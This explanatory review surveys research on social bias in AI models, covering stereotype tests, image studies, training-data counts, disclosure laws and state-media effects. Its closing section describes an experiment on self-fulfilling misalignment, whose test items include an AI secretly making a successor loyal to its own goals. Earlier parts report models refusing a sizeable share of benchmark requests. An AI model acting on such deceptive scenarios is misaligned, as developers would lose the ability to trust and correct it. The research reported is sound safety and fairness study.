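Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the reverse on race and gender, writing more under the stereotypical rule. It refused 21% of all requests, mostly under that rule, whereas o3-mini refused 6%, mostly under the stereotype-breaking one. The researchers suspect that safety training explains Claude's results. Claude discussed bias in its reasoning far more often than the other models did, but this did not explain why it wrote more under one rule than the other.

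All five models also wrote more when the rule paired flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. The test evidently detects pairings that run against familiar patterns, including harmless ones, so calling the extra tokens prejudice would overstate the result. Longer reasoning also does not establish that anyone would get a worse result, because every answer in the test could still be correct.

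### Open-ended stories and pictures

#### StereoTales

Open-ended tests come closer to ordinary use because the model decides what to include. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune and colleagues, most of them at the company Giskard AI, prompted 23 models in ten languages to write short stories. Each prompt specified one trait of the main character, such as a high income, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. Three language models then read each of the roughly 650,000 stories and recorded the character's other traits.

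The researchers looked for traits that appeared together unusually often, using a ratio called lift:

Lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

If 5% of all characters were Jewish, but 12% of those with high incomes were, the lift would be 2.4 (invented figures). The researchers kept the 1,580 statistically significant pairs with a lift of at least 2. They asked 247 people in the United Kingdom whether each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype, and counted a pair as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

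Each model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations, along with about 200 benign ones, such as older people being retired. All 23 models linked non-binary characters with the arts and creative industries, and 12 linked Jewish characters with finance. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. Larger and more capable models did no better.

The harmful associations varied greatly with the language of the prompt. In a given model, about half of them appeared in no more than two languages. For example, stories in English tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated, and a link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages that the models tied to developing countries. Testing only in English would miss many of these associations.

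Lift compares a model's outputs with each other, not with the world or the model's training data, so a high value can reflect a real pattern. The cut-off of 2 also means the test can't flag very common traits. If 60% of all characters were women, even a job held only by women would have a lift of 1.67.

#### Photos, storyboards and comics

Park, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, similarly moved from single pictures to stories. The KAIST researchers used 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean, that describe two people and leave open which of them has some trait or difficulty. Six models turned each prompt into a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic. The researchers labeled each result as biased, neutral or the reverse of the stereotype.

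The four proprietary models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, gave biased results in 25.9% of photos. The share was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 percentage points higher for comics. Some of the additional bias was in the reasons given for a character's failure to help. The pictures showed a truck driver failing to help because of confusion or incompetence, but an optometrist because of a busy schedule.

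Much of the increase comes from the model having to choose an outcome, because a comic has to show what happened. Fewer results were therefore neutral, and more of them reversed the stereotype. The published shares imply that about 12% of the photos reversed it, compared with about 37% of the comics. In the English comics, biased and reversed results were almost equal, at 42% and 41%. A longer format exposes more stereotypes, but the increase does not mean that comics are more skewed toward the stereotype.

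A model can also produce neutral results because it fails at the task. The two open models, FLUX.1-dev and SDXL, were neutral 93.6% of the time, largely because they could not follow the prompts well enough to show who was who.

### Searching for prompts that expose bias

People who write test prompts tend to think of the same stereotypes, and developers can tune a model to pass those. The search method of *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* has software look for others. A language model writes a prompt piece by piece, under instructions not to reveal gender. At each step, a small classifier reads the image model's internal activity and estimates whether the picture will show, say, a man. The search favors prompts s with a high value of

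J(s) = log P(s) + λ · log(average probability that the picture shows a man)

The first term rewards natural wording, and λ sets how much weight the bias gets. Without the first term, such a search can produce gibberish like "nurse kerala matplotlib tbody".

The search found that adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. It also worked on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had retrained to reduce bias. Ordinary prompts written by people gave 49% men, which looks balanced, but the prompts from the search gave 76%. Searching the same retrained model for prompts that favored women had a smaller effect, lowering the share of men only to 42%.

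These figures come from prompts chosen to be bad, so they don't show what a typical user would get. The method also needs access to the model's internal activity, so it can't be used on most commercial products unless the company runs the search itself.

### Separating the model's disparity from the world's

Suppose a model writes thousands of profiles of workers in which men earn $13,000 more than women on average, while the gap in survey data is $10,000 (these figures are invented). Subtracting one gap from the other attributes $3,000 to the model, but it doesn't show which of the model's assumptions is responsible. To find out, causal fairness analysis replaces one real-world mechanism at a time with the model's version.

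| Who assigns the jobs | Who assigns the salaries | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| The real world | The real world | $10,000 |
| The real world | The model | $11,000 |
| The model | The model | $13,000 |

In the second row, the researchers give the model real workers and their jobs and ask it only for salaries. The gap grows by $1,000, so the model exaggerates either the difference in pay between men and women in the same jobs or the difference in pay between the jobs men and women hold. When the model also assigns the jobs, the gap grows by another $2,000, so it sorts men and women into jobs more unequally than the real labor market does.

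Earlier causal methods dealt mainly with software that predicts one outcome, such as whether someone will repay a loan, for people whose other traits come from the real world. A generative model can invent all the traits, so each link between them may be wrong. These errors may cancel out. For example, a model that exaggerates how unevenly groups are divided among jobs but understates the pay gap within each job could match the overall pay gap in a survey exactly, so a simple count would not reveal either error.

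The method would help explain a finding in *StereoTales*. English-language stories linked Christians with several harmful stereotypes, apparently because the models often made Christian characters working-class Latin American immigrants. Le Jeune and colleagues could not separate the effect of religion from that of class or origin, because doing so would have required assumptions about which traits influence which, and they wanted to avoid such assumptions.

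The main drawback of causal analysis is that its results depend on a diagram of causes that the data can't fully confirm, and the split can change with the order in which one replaces the mechanisms. Causal analysis also doesn't settle whether the real-world $10,000 gap is fair.

### Objections to the tests

#### Unstable wording

Gao and Kreiss tested six open language models on prompts about people with features such as a mustache or long hair. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it looked like a test instruction, then measured how far the model's pronouns shifted:

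APD = ½ · Σ |P₁(g) − P₂(g)|

The sum covers "he", "she" and "they". If one wording gives these pronouns probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and another gives 30%, 20% and 50%, the shift is 0.4. Most models had an average shift of about 0.5, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). Wording that resembled a bias test made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. Small edits to prompts from earlier studies often changed the pattern of bias or reversed it.

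Researchers often average results over many wordings, as Bai and colleagues did with more than 33,000 prompts. Averaging removes the effects of particular phrasings, but it doesn't help if every wording looks like a test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the Implicit Association Test by its initials in about 16% of Lee and Lai's trials. Prompts that resemble ordinary requests, such as requests for stories, address this problem better.

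#### Guessing gender and race from appearance

Large image studies rely on software to label the people in pictures, and a real person's looks do not settle their gender or race. But the people in generated pictures do not exist and have no identity beyond what a viewer would see, so apparent gender is a reasonable thing to measure.

Labels assigned by software can still be wrong. On 1,000 generated pictures labeled by ten human annotators, the CLIP model matched the annotators on race 71.4% of the time and on age only 37.9%. Luo and colleagues trained a newer model for the task, which reached 98.6% on race and 95.2% on age. Even small error rates can make an extreme skew look milder. If 2% of the people in a set are women and the software mislabels 5% of each sex, it will label 6.8% of the set as women.

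Better software does not solve problems with the categories themselves. *BiasIG* uses two sexes and four racial groups, and leaves out Hispanic and Latino people because identifying them by sight would have meant relying on stereotypes. That choice is defensible, but it means the benchmark cannot detect when images leave out a group that makes up about a fifth of the American population.

#### English-centered categories

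Many tests use English prompts, American racial categories and American job statistics. *Bias in AI systems* describes a benchmark of 350,000 English prompts and responses in which five American crowd workers rated each response. In Park and colleagues' study, Korean prompts produced 7.2 points more biased results than English ones, and some pictures of Korean scenes had Western backgrounds or Japanese text.

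*StereoTales* addresses this objection more fully than most, since native speakers translated all the prompts by hand. But its 79 trait values are the same in every language, and 89.9% of its British raters were white. Le Jeune and colleagues chose a uniform panel because raters from different cultures might have disagreed too much to give a clear signal. They accept that the panel probably missed stereotypes that are harmful elsewhere, and published the data so that other panels can rate it.

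#### From test scores to harm

An accurate bias score can still be a poor guide to how a model affects people. Psychologists have long debated whether the human Implicit Association Test predicts behavior, and the same question applies to the versions for AI. Bai and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that scores and decisions are linked. In GPT-4, each additional point on the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7.

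That result is weaker than it looks. GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so its word pairs were already in context when it made the decision. The decisions also closely mirrored the word lists, as the researchers acknowledge. They recommend the word test as a first indicator of where to look, which is a more defensible claim. An employer who wants to know whether a hiring tool discriminates would learn more by giving it real job descriptions and matched applications.

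## Comparing what is in the data with what comes out

A fair test can show that a hiring tool discriminates without showing why. The simplest way to look for a cause in the training data is to count how often a pairing occurs there, such as the word "nurse" with pictures of women, and compare that with how often it occurs in the model's outputs. A match for one word could be a coincidence, so researchers repeat this for thousands of words and check how well the counts predict the outputs.

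For images, someone also has to record who is in the training pictures, because captions often leave that out.

### Labeling 200 million people

For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Leander Girrbach and colleagues labeled the people in a LAION collection of 400 million images. They worked with 90.7% of the original collection because LAION distributes links instead of the images themselves, and some links no longer worked.

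Detection software drew a box around each person it found, 276.8 million boxes in all. The researchers dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size automated gender labels no longer reliably matched human ones. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

To label gender, the researchers used three existing models to sort a sample of 3 million boxes into female, male, mixed and unclear. They selected 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed, trained a smaller classifier on most of them, and ran it on the whole collection. On boxes held back from training, the classifier matched the agreed label 97.2% of the time. A similar classifier for seven racial and ethnic groups reached 87.4%.

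Those percentages measure agreement with other software, so two people also labeled 648 of the images. The classifier never labeled someone male when they chose female, or the reverse, although it sometimes guessed a gender from clothing when they chose "unclear". Race was harder to label. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.638 against the two people, who scored 0.654 against each other. The classifier was therefore about as reliable as a second person, but two people often disagree about a stranger's race in a photograph.

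### Who appears, and beside which words

Men made up about 42% of the labeled people and women 35%, and the rest were mixed or unclear. Girrbach and colleagues write that this imbalance explains why CLIP models treat men as the default. That seems too strong, since men are only about 55% of those labeled as men or women. About 28% of the boxes showed White people, roughly four times as many as showed Black people, the next largest group. The classifier could not assign a race in more than half of the boxes.

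The researchers then searched the captions for 63 words related to crime, such as "burglar", "fraud" and "arrest". For each group they calculated

Δ = (share of people in images with crime words) / (share of people in the whole collection) − 1

If a group's share rose from 10% to 15% (invented figures), Δ would be +50%.

| Group | Change in share when the caption has a crime word |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
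| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

A crime word in a caption does not mean that the caption accuses the person in the picture. The list includes "prosecution", "warrant" and "battery", so a prosecutor or a man holding a phone battery could count. This matters less for what a model learns, because CLIP training matches whole captions with whole images and can link a group with crime regardless of whom the caption accuses. The Middle Eastern figure is less certain than the figure for men, because the group is small and annotators often confused it with others.

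Negative wording followed a similar pattern. Among captions that were not neutral, software rated 33% of those for pictures of men as negative, compared with 21% for women and 40% for Middle Eastern people. A hate-speech detector, however, gave higher scores to captions of women than to those of men. It specializes in detecting hatred of women and immigrants, and many of its high scores went to sexual content.

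### How well the counts predict the models

#### The transfer test

The test used words for social roles and traits, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, the researchers took the images whose captions contained it, kept those that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They left out words that appeared in fewer than 100 captions.

They then measured the same link in CLIP models trained on LAION-400M. The score for a word c works like the association test on word embeddings, except that it compares the word with pictures:

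d(c) = (average cos(x, c) over pictures of women − average cos(y, c) over pictures of men) / (standard deviation of cos(w, c) over all the pictures)

A positive score means that the word lies closer to pictures of women.

For Stable Diffusion, the researchers measured the share of women in generated pictures. They gave versions 1.1 and 1.4 the prompt "A picture of a …" with each of 3,710 words, aiming for 100 usable pictures per word and version, or 742,000 in total. A picture was usable if it showed exactly one person whom software could label male or female.

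#### What R² means

The researchers reported the match between data and model as R². Suppose someone has to guess the share of women that Stable Diffusion draws for each word. Without the training data, the best they can do is guess the overall average every time. With the counts, they can fit a straight line that predicts a higher share for words that appear more often with women. R² is the fraction of the squared error that the line removes:

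R² = 1 − (squared errors from the line) / (squared errors from the average)

R² was 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. For CLIP it was 0.71 when the test pictures came from LAION-400M itself, and 0.57 and 0.64 with pictures from two other collections. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models, but the fit was weaker for a second list of words, which had more adjectives and other general terms.

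An R² of 0.64 is high for such a crude predictor, but 36% of the squared error remains. The typical miss is therefore still √0.36, or 60%, as large as it would be from guessing the average every time. If guessing the average missed by 30 percentage points (an invented figure), guessing from the counts would miss by 18.

R² also doesn't measure how closely a model's outputs match its data. A model that drew 20 percentage points fewer women than the data for every word would have an R² of 1, because the counts would predict its outputs perfectly. Girrbach and colleagues suspect that Stable Diffusion pushes gender shares toward the extremes, a form of amplification. Many words that appear mostly with women in the data still produced mostly images of men. The "60–70% of gender bias" in the paper's summary therefore refers to differences between words, not the size of the bias.

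#### What the result leaves open

The correlation does not prove that the counted pairings cause the bias. The word "nurse" may appear with pictures of women and also with other words that often accompany such pictures, and a model could learn the bias from either. Testing this requires changing the data and retraining the model, as *Rewriting History* (2025) did by swapping gendered pronouns in documents that mention certain professions.

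The labeling could also make the match look closer than it is. One of the three models that supplied labels for the training pictures also labeled the generated ones. If it infers gender from clothing in both, the same mistakes will appear in both sets of labels.

The counts worked less well within narrow groups of words. Of 59 crime words, all but "felony" leaned male in both the data and CLIP, but the counts poorly predicted which ones leaned most. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to the small sample. The near-uniform male lean may also have left little to predict.

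The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white. The test also doesn't cover current closed models, which have different data, post-training and hidden instructions.

#### The unexplained third

Roughly a third of the variation remains unexplained. Some of it may come from the model itself, through sampling or the way training works, but several other possible explanations involve the data. Direct counts miss indirect associations, such as a possible link from "nursery" to women through "pink", and Girrbach and colleagues consider these the most promising place to look. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only one to three points, so the shape of the relationship accounts for little of the unexplained variation.

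The comparison for Stable Diffusion also used a stand-in, LAION-400M, for the real training data. Both versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a much larger collection that the researchers expected to resemble LAION-400M. Stable Diffusion 1 also processes prompts with a text encoder that OpenAI trained on a private collection, and counting LAION images cannot show what that encoder learned.

Measurement error also accounts for some of the remainder. With 100 pictures per word, chance can shift a share by up to about ten points, and some words, like "president", cover several kinds of people.

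### Searching text

Counting word pairings in text doesn't require detection software, but raw counts can mislead because men's words are often more common overall. *SPAGBias*, a study of gender and places, corrects for this by dividing the number of sentences that pair a place with women's words by a total for women's words, and doing the same for men. It then divides each gender's rate by the sum of the two rates. In an invented example, if 3% of women's words and 2% of men's appeared with "kitchen", the score for women would be 0.6, even if more sentences paired "kitchen" with men's words.

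The harder problem is size. Reading trillions of tokens for each query would take far too long, so search tools prepare an index in advance. *Infini-gram* (2024) uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of "the nurse said she" are therefore next to each other in the list. The software finds the first and last by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 40 steps for each in a list of a trillion entries, and calculates the count from their places in the list.

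The index covered 5 trillion tokens, and on one large corpus a count took less than 20 milliseconds on average. The tool can also retrieve documents that contain several phrases, so a researcher can read the matches and check whether "she" refers to the nurse or the patient.

Such an index takes up several times as much space as the text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a compressed index, borrowed from genetics research, that takes up 44% as much space as the text but is slower to search. It indexed two open training sets and three Common Crawl releases from early 2025. Exact search misses other wordings of the same idea. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) also finds phrases with similar words, and its tests included FineWeb-Edu, which has more than a trillion tokens.

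*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that traces a language model's output back to trillions of training tokens. The system starts from a response instead of a researcher's query. It looks for the longest stretches of the response that appear word for word in the training data, retrieves the documents that contain them, and ranks those documents by relevance.

OLMoTrace is seriously limited by its dependence on exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. It did well on very short passages, but on those longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source much lower than another method did, because each new name broke the match. Stereotypes pose a similar difficulty, since a model can write a new story about a timid secretary without repeating a sentence from its training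 data.

Even when a model's output closely matches the training counts, the match may not show that the model learned the counts for each word. In 221 of the 243 cases where one speech translation model in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* chose a masculine form in Spanish, that form was also the more common one in training. But the training data leaned clearly male, so a model that always chose the masculine would also match the majority for most words. Counts and output can also lean in opposite directions. Gadhia and Hoyle counted gender in OLMo 3's fine-tuning examples for 15 occupations and found that most occupations leaned male, yet the model produced a surplus of female characters.

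### What disclosure laws reveal

All these methods need a copy of the training data, so researchers can't use them on the leading commercial models. Two laws now require developers to publish at least a description of their data.

#### California's AB 2013

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI offered to the public to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points, licensing, personal information, cleaning, collection dates and the use of synthetic data (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

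Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law requires a "high-level summary" of training data but never defines "high-level". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published disclosures by the deadline, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, but OpenAI's groups its data into broad categories such as public material, partnerships and users. Readers can learn from this that conversations with users may have shaped a model, but not how often its training text paired "doctor" with "he".

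The developer xAI is challenging the law as compelled speech and says even a partial account of its sources could help rivals. California replies that the summaries help people judge where a system's biases might come from. On March 4 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. On November 18 an appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal, and it had not published a decision by November 28.

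#### The European Union's summaries

The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of the training data for each general-purpose model, and enforcement began on August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) aims partly to help companies assess the diversity of the data so that they can guard against discrimination. But the template does not require the exact mix of sources, and it calls for the amount of data only in three very broad bands. It also requires a summary of the most heavily used web domains, which for large companies means the top 10% by amount of content. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

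OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives little detail about the model's data. The model learned from more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, with "strong English coverage". The summary names Common Crawl but not the releases used, describes the main websites by type, and gives no breakdown of the people in the images. The collection period it lists for crawled data begins around March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI was founded, so the date presumably refers to older material.

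OpenAI reports using synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so GPT-6 Astra could have inherited skews from those models. OpenAI also says that when it uses public web datasets, it takes steps to follow the instructions websites give its crawler. If this removes old copies of pages from sites that now block the crawler, the loss of reliable news sources could be larger than the loss from new crawls alone.

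These gaps are common. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz) found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Many had appeared by August, but the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled and that most did not identify their Common Crawl releases. An outsider who knew the release number could search the raw pages with a tool like *Infini-gram mini*, but not the filtered version the model learned from.

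The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an online tracker, now lists 80 training-data summaries and 46 models that seem to need one but lack it. It gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while Apertus, an open Swiss model, gets an A and an A+. The grades assess the summaries, not the data itself. Bria 3.2, an image generator, gets an A+ for usefulness partly because its developer reports using only licensed data, and the template requires little detail about licensed data.

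Neither law requires a developer to publish a table of how often each occupation appears with women and men in its training data, though the developer could do so without identifying any book or website.

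## Changing the data and training again

Counting cannot show what a model would have produced from different data. To find out, researchers can change the data themselves. They train two models in the same way, alter one part of the training data for one of them, and compare the outputs:

effect of X = B(D + X) − B(D + Z)

Here B is a measurement of the output, such as the share of women among generated doctors. D is the data that both models share, X is the material under test, and Z is an equal amount of other material. The comparison needs Z because any extra training changes a model. Suppose that adding 10,000 articles about female surgeons raises the share of women from 30% to 38%, while adding 10,000 ordinary articles about hospitals raises it to 35%. Then only three of the eight percentage points come from the articles being about women.

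Because the researchers decide which model gets X, nothing else in the data can vary with it, unlike in a count. They can change anything from a single document to millions of web pages. Chance is still a problem, though. Yahia and colleagues found that a different random starting point can shift a bias score considerably.

Most researchers can't afford to train a large model even once, so they train small ones or train an existing model further. Either method can show that a change in the data caused a change in the behavior of the model they trained. Researchers then have to judge whether the same change would affect a commercial chatbot in the same way.

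### State media and answers about governments

A government that controls the press also controls part of what a web crawler collects. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated whether this affects chatbots' answers about politics. They could not retrain ChatGPT without state media, so they combined evidence from six studies, five of them on China. Only study 3 changed the training data.

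| Study | Main result | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search of an open training set | 1.64% of Chinese documents match state-coordinated media | State text is in the data |
| 2. Half-phrases for commercial models to complete | Models complete 3% to almost 10% of state phrases | Commercial models have probably learned from such text |
| 3. Further pretraining of an open model | After 6,400 documents, answers are more pro-government almost 80% of the time | Cause, in that model |
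| 4. The same questions in Chinese and English | Human raters find the Chinese answer more favorable in 75.3% of pairs | The language of the question changes the answer, for whatever reason |
| 5. The same test with real users' questions | Same direction | The difference can reach ordinary users |
| 6. Questions about 37 countries | Less press freedom goes with more favorable answers in the national language | A correlation |

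#### State text in the training data

Waight and colleagues call a text state-coordinated if the Chinese government scripted or selected it. They searched the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training set made from Common Crawl, for overlaps with two collections of these texts. The first contained about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The second contained nearly 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

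Each pair of documents got a score from 0 to 1 for how much their five-word sequences overlapped, and a score of 0.2 or more counted as a match. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs just above that cut-off. One judged that in 86% of the pairs, one document had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The other assistant judged that this was true of 95%.

Political pages matched far more often than average. Between 3.28% and 23.98% of them matched, depending on the leader or institution they mentioned, while pages about soccer or the weather stayed near the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copied text.

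The researchers also note that the matching documents outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. That comparison is lopsided because it counts copied passages from anywhere on the web but pages from only one site. When they searched for passages copied from Wikipedia in the same way, the ratio was still large, at 12 to 1.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so study 2 tested whether their models had memorized phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The researchers gave each model the first ten words of each of 1,000 twenty-word phrases, with the temperature set to zero. A phrase counted as memorized if the number of edits needed to turn the completion into the real ending was less than 40% of its length. The models completed these phrases at least as often as common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

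Memorization explains the completions of state phrases better than guessing does. A model might guess an ending if only one is plausible, but about 6% of the state phrases' openings had a single continuation in CulturaX, compared with 44% for the ordinary phrases. Even so, a memorized slogan need not affect how favorably a model describes anyone.

#### The pretraining experiment

For study 3, the researchers continued pretraining three copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length, and the third on CulturaX documents of similar length that did not overlap with state-coordinated media. They used 64,000 documents for each copy and saved a version after every 6,400. They then trained every saved version on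 the same English instructions so that it could answer questions.

GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of the original model, which had the same instruction training but no extra Chinese text. A result of 50% would mean no overall change. All three kinds of text made the answers more favorable to the government, and scripted news had the strongest effect. The CulturaX documents are Z in the formula, so the effect of the scripts is the difference between the scripted copy's result and the CulturaX copy's, which is smaller than the scripted copy's full rise above 50%.

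When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the CulturaX copy both said yes. The copy trained on scripted news denied it and called China a democracy. Single answers can mislead, though. When asked whether Chinese local elections are fair, even the CulturaX copy said yes, while the copy trained on unscripted state news mentioned unfair rules.

This is good causal evidence that state-scripted text can shift a model's answers. It is weaker evidence that the scripting itself causes the shift, because the matching used broad topics such as "local politics", and the two kinds of news may still have covered different events.

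There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect in a commercial model. Llama read the state text last, and later material tends to have more influence. The researchers advise caution about the result for this reason in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, their plain-language account in Good Authority. They also trained a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model to save computing power. The effect shrank when the instruction training was in Chinese, which suggests that post-training in a language can offset some of what a model learned in that language during pretraining. The main result held up in a repeat with the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

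#### From Llama to commercial chatbots

The scripted news affected Llama's answers most in Chinese. It had smaller effects in Japanese and Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese, and it also affected answers in English. If commercial models learned from similar text, they should also be more favorable to the Chinese government when answering in Chinese than in English.

Study 4 tested this prediction. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in the two languages, after the researchers had translated the answers so that the raters could not tell which language each came from. For questions that were not about China, the raters chose the answer from the Chinese prompt 52.8% of the time, close to chance. For questions about China, with a language model as the judge, the share of choices that went to the answer from the Chinese prompt ranged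 from 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus.

The questions differed only in language, so the change of language caused these differences. This doesn't show that state media caused them. People who write in Chinese may describe China more favorably than people who write in English, even without official direction, and a model would learn that too. The Llama experiment suggests that both influences matter, since ordinary Chinese text also made the answers more favorable to the government. But much of that text presumably comes from a censored web, so it doesn't reliably show what people would write freely.

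For study 5, the researchers used questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from real ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites, and the difference between languages remained. They also examined how people use ChatGPT for Chinese politics. About half of the requests in their sample were for text such as school essays or work documents, so a slant in the model can also reach people who read those texts without using ChatGPT themselves.

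Study 6 extended the test to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. For countries with little press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favorable to those in power than answers in English. For countries with the most press freedom, the two were about equally favorable or the English answers were more favorable. The pattern was specific to questions about the country itself, so these languages do not make the models more positive about every government.

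But countries with little press freedom differ from freer ones in other ways, including how much of their language is online, so the correlation could have several causes. Only six of the 37 countries fall into the lowest category of the press freedom index the researchers used. The researchers argue that state influence on training data is the explanation that best fits all six studies together.

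That seems right about the direction of the effect, but nobody knows how much of the gap in a commercial model comes from state media and how much from other Chinese writing or from post-training. The researchers also have no evidence that governments were trying to influence chatbots. The scripts were propaganda for human readers, and the slant in the models was probably a side effect.

#### Newer models

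By the time the paper appeared, the companies had essentially retired the models in it, so the researchers repeated studies 2, 4 and 6 with newer ones and put the results on a companion website. Its *Model Audit* page covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. When asked about Chinese leaders and institutions, all nine still gave more favorable answers in Chinese than in English. The *Cross-National Audit* page shows the same link with press freedom as before.

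These figures are not directly comparable with the originals because the replication leaves out questions that a model refused in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions in the language test, so its result covers only the questions it answered in both languages.

The gap between a model's answers in two languages is an incomplete measure of slant. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, answered questions about China more favorably in Chinese than in English in only 59% of comparisons, because its English answers were already strongly pro-government. The *Cross-Model Audit* page avoids this problem by comparing different models in the same language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is the most pro-China model in both languages. A company could also close the gap in its own chatbot, for example by translating every question into one language before the model answers, without removing the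 influence of state media.

*Memorization Evidence* reports that the newer models also complete memorized phrases more often than the older ones, and that they still complete state phrases more often than general web text. Part of the increase may come from the scoring. The replication searches for the right ending anywhere in a completion, and the newer models had more chances to produce a match because they could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones.

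The pretraining experiment is missing from this update, so the causal evidence still comes from two fairly small open models. The evidence about current chatbots is indirect.

### Text about AI and the choices models make

Web text also describes AI, often as deceiving people or refusing to be shut down. Researchers call a model misaligned when it acts against its developers' intentions in ways like these. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* discusses the worry that training on such descriptions could make a model behave this way, which researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment.

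Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by comparing four language models that differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. Each training run took roughly 20,000 hours of computing time on Nvidia's H100 chips.

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents about AI, using a list of terms that flagged about 9% of the pretraining data, and replaced them with repeats of the remaining documents. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice and behaved either badly or well. These included stories and imitation news articles, research papers and lecture transcripts.

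The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The researchers asked every question in several wordings and with the options in both orders. They wrote synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the questions and held out the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to see whether the effects would carry over to them.

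The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The last column shows results on the questions with matching documents after all four models had the same post-training.

| What the model read about AI | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 41% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | 27% |
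| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 12% |

The cleanest comparison is between the bottom two rows, because both models were trained on the same amount of synthetic text. They differ by 34 percentage points on the held-out questions, so the content of the documents had a large effect, even in situations they didn't describe. The good documents often showed the AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model can learn more from these examples than from training data that leaves such choices out, which would explain why adding good examples worked better than filtering.

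The evidence for harm is much weaker. The bad documents raised misaligned choices by six points on the questions they matched and had no effect on the held-out ones. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so a result of 51% doesn't show a preference for bad behavior.

The result changed with the timing of the bad documents. When the researchers saved them for the last 1% of training, the model chose the misaligned action 73.5% of the time on matching questions and 67.9% on held-out ones. It had trained on only about a tenth as many tokens of synthetic text as the model that got such documents throughout. Like the Llama experiment, this suggests that the data a model is trained on last can have an outsized effect.

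Post-training also changed the models' ranking. The model trained on text about bad AI throughout went from the worst of the four to the second best, ahead of the model trained on almost no text about AI. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to recognize and suppress in later training, but they did not test this. The models given the bad documents late in training still did worse than the ordinary one, with misaligned choice rates of 47% and 48%.

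#### How far the result goes

Tice and colleagues could not afford to train each model several times from different starting points. Instead, they varied the wording of the questions, which shows how stable one model's answers are but not whether a second training run would produce the same model. A difference as large as 40% versus 6% is unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference of six percentage points could be.

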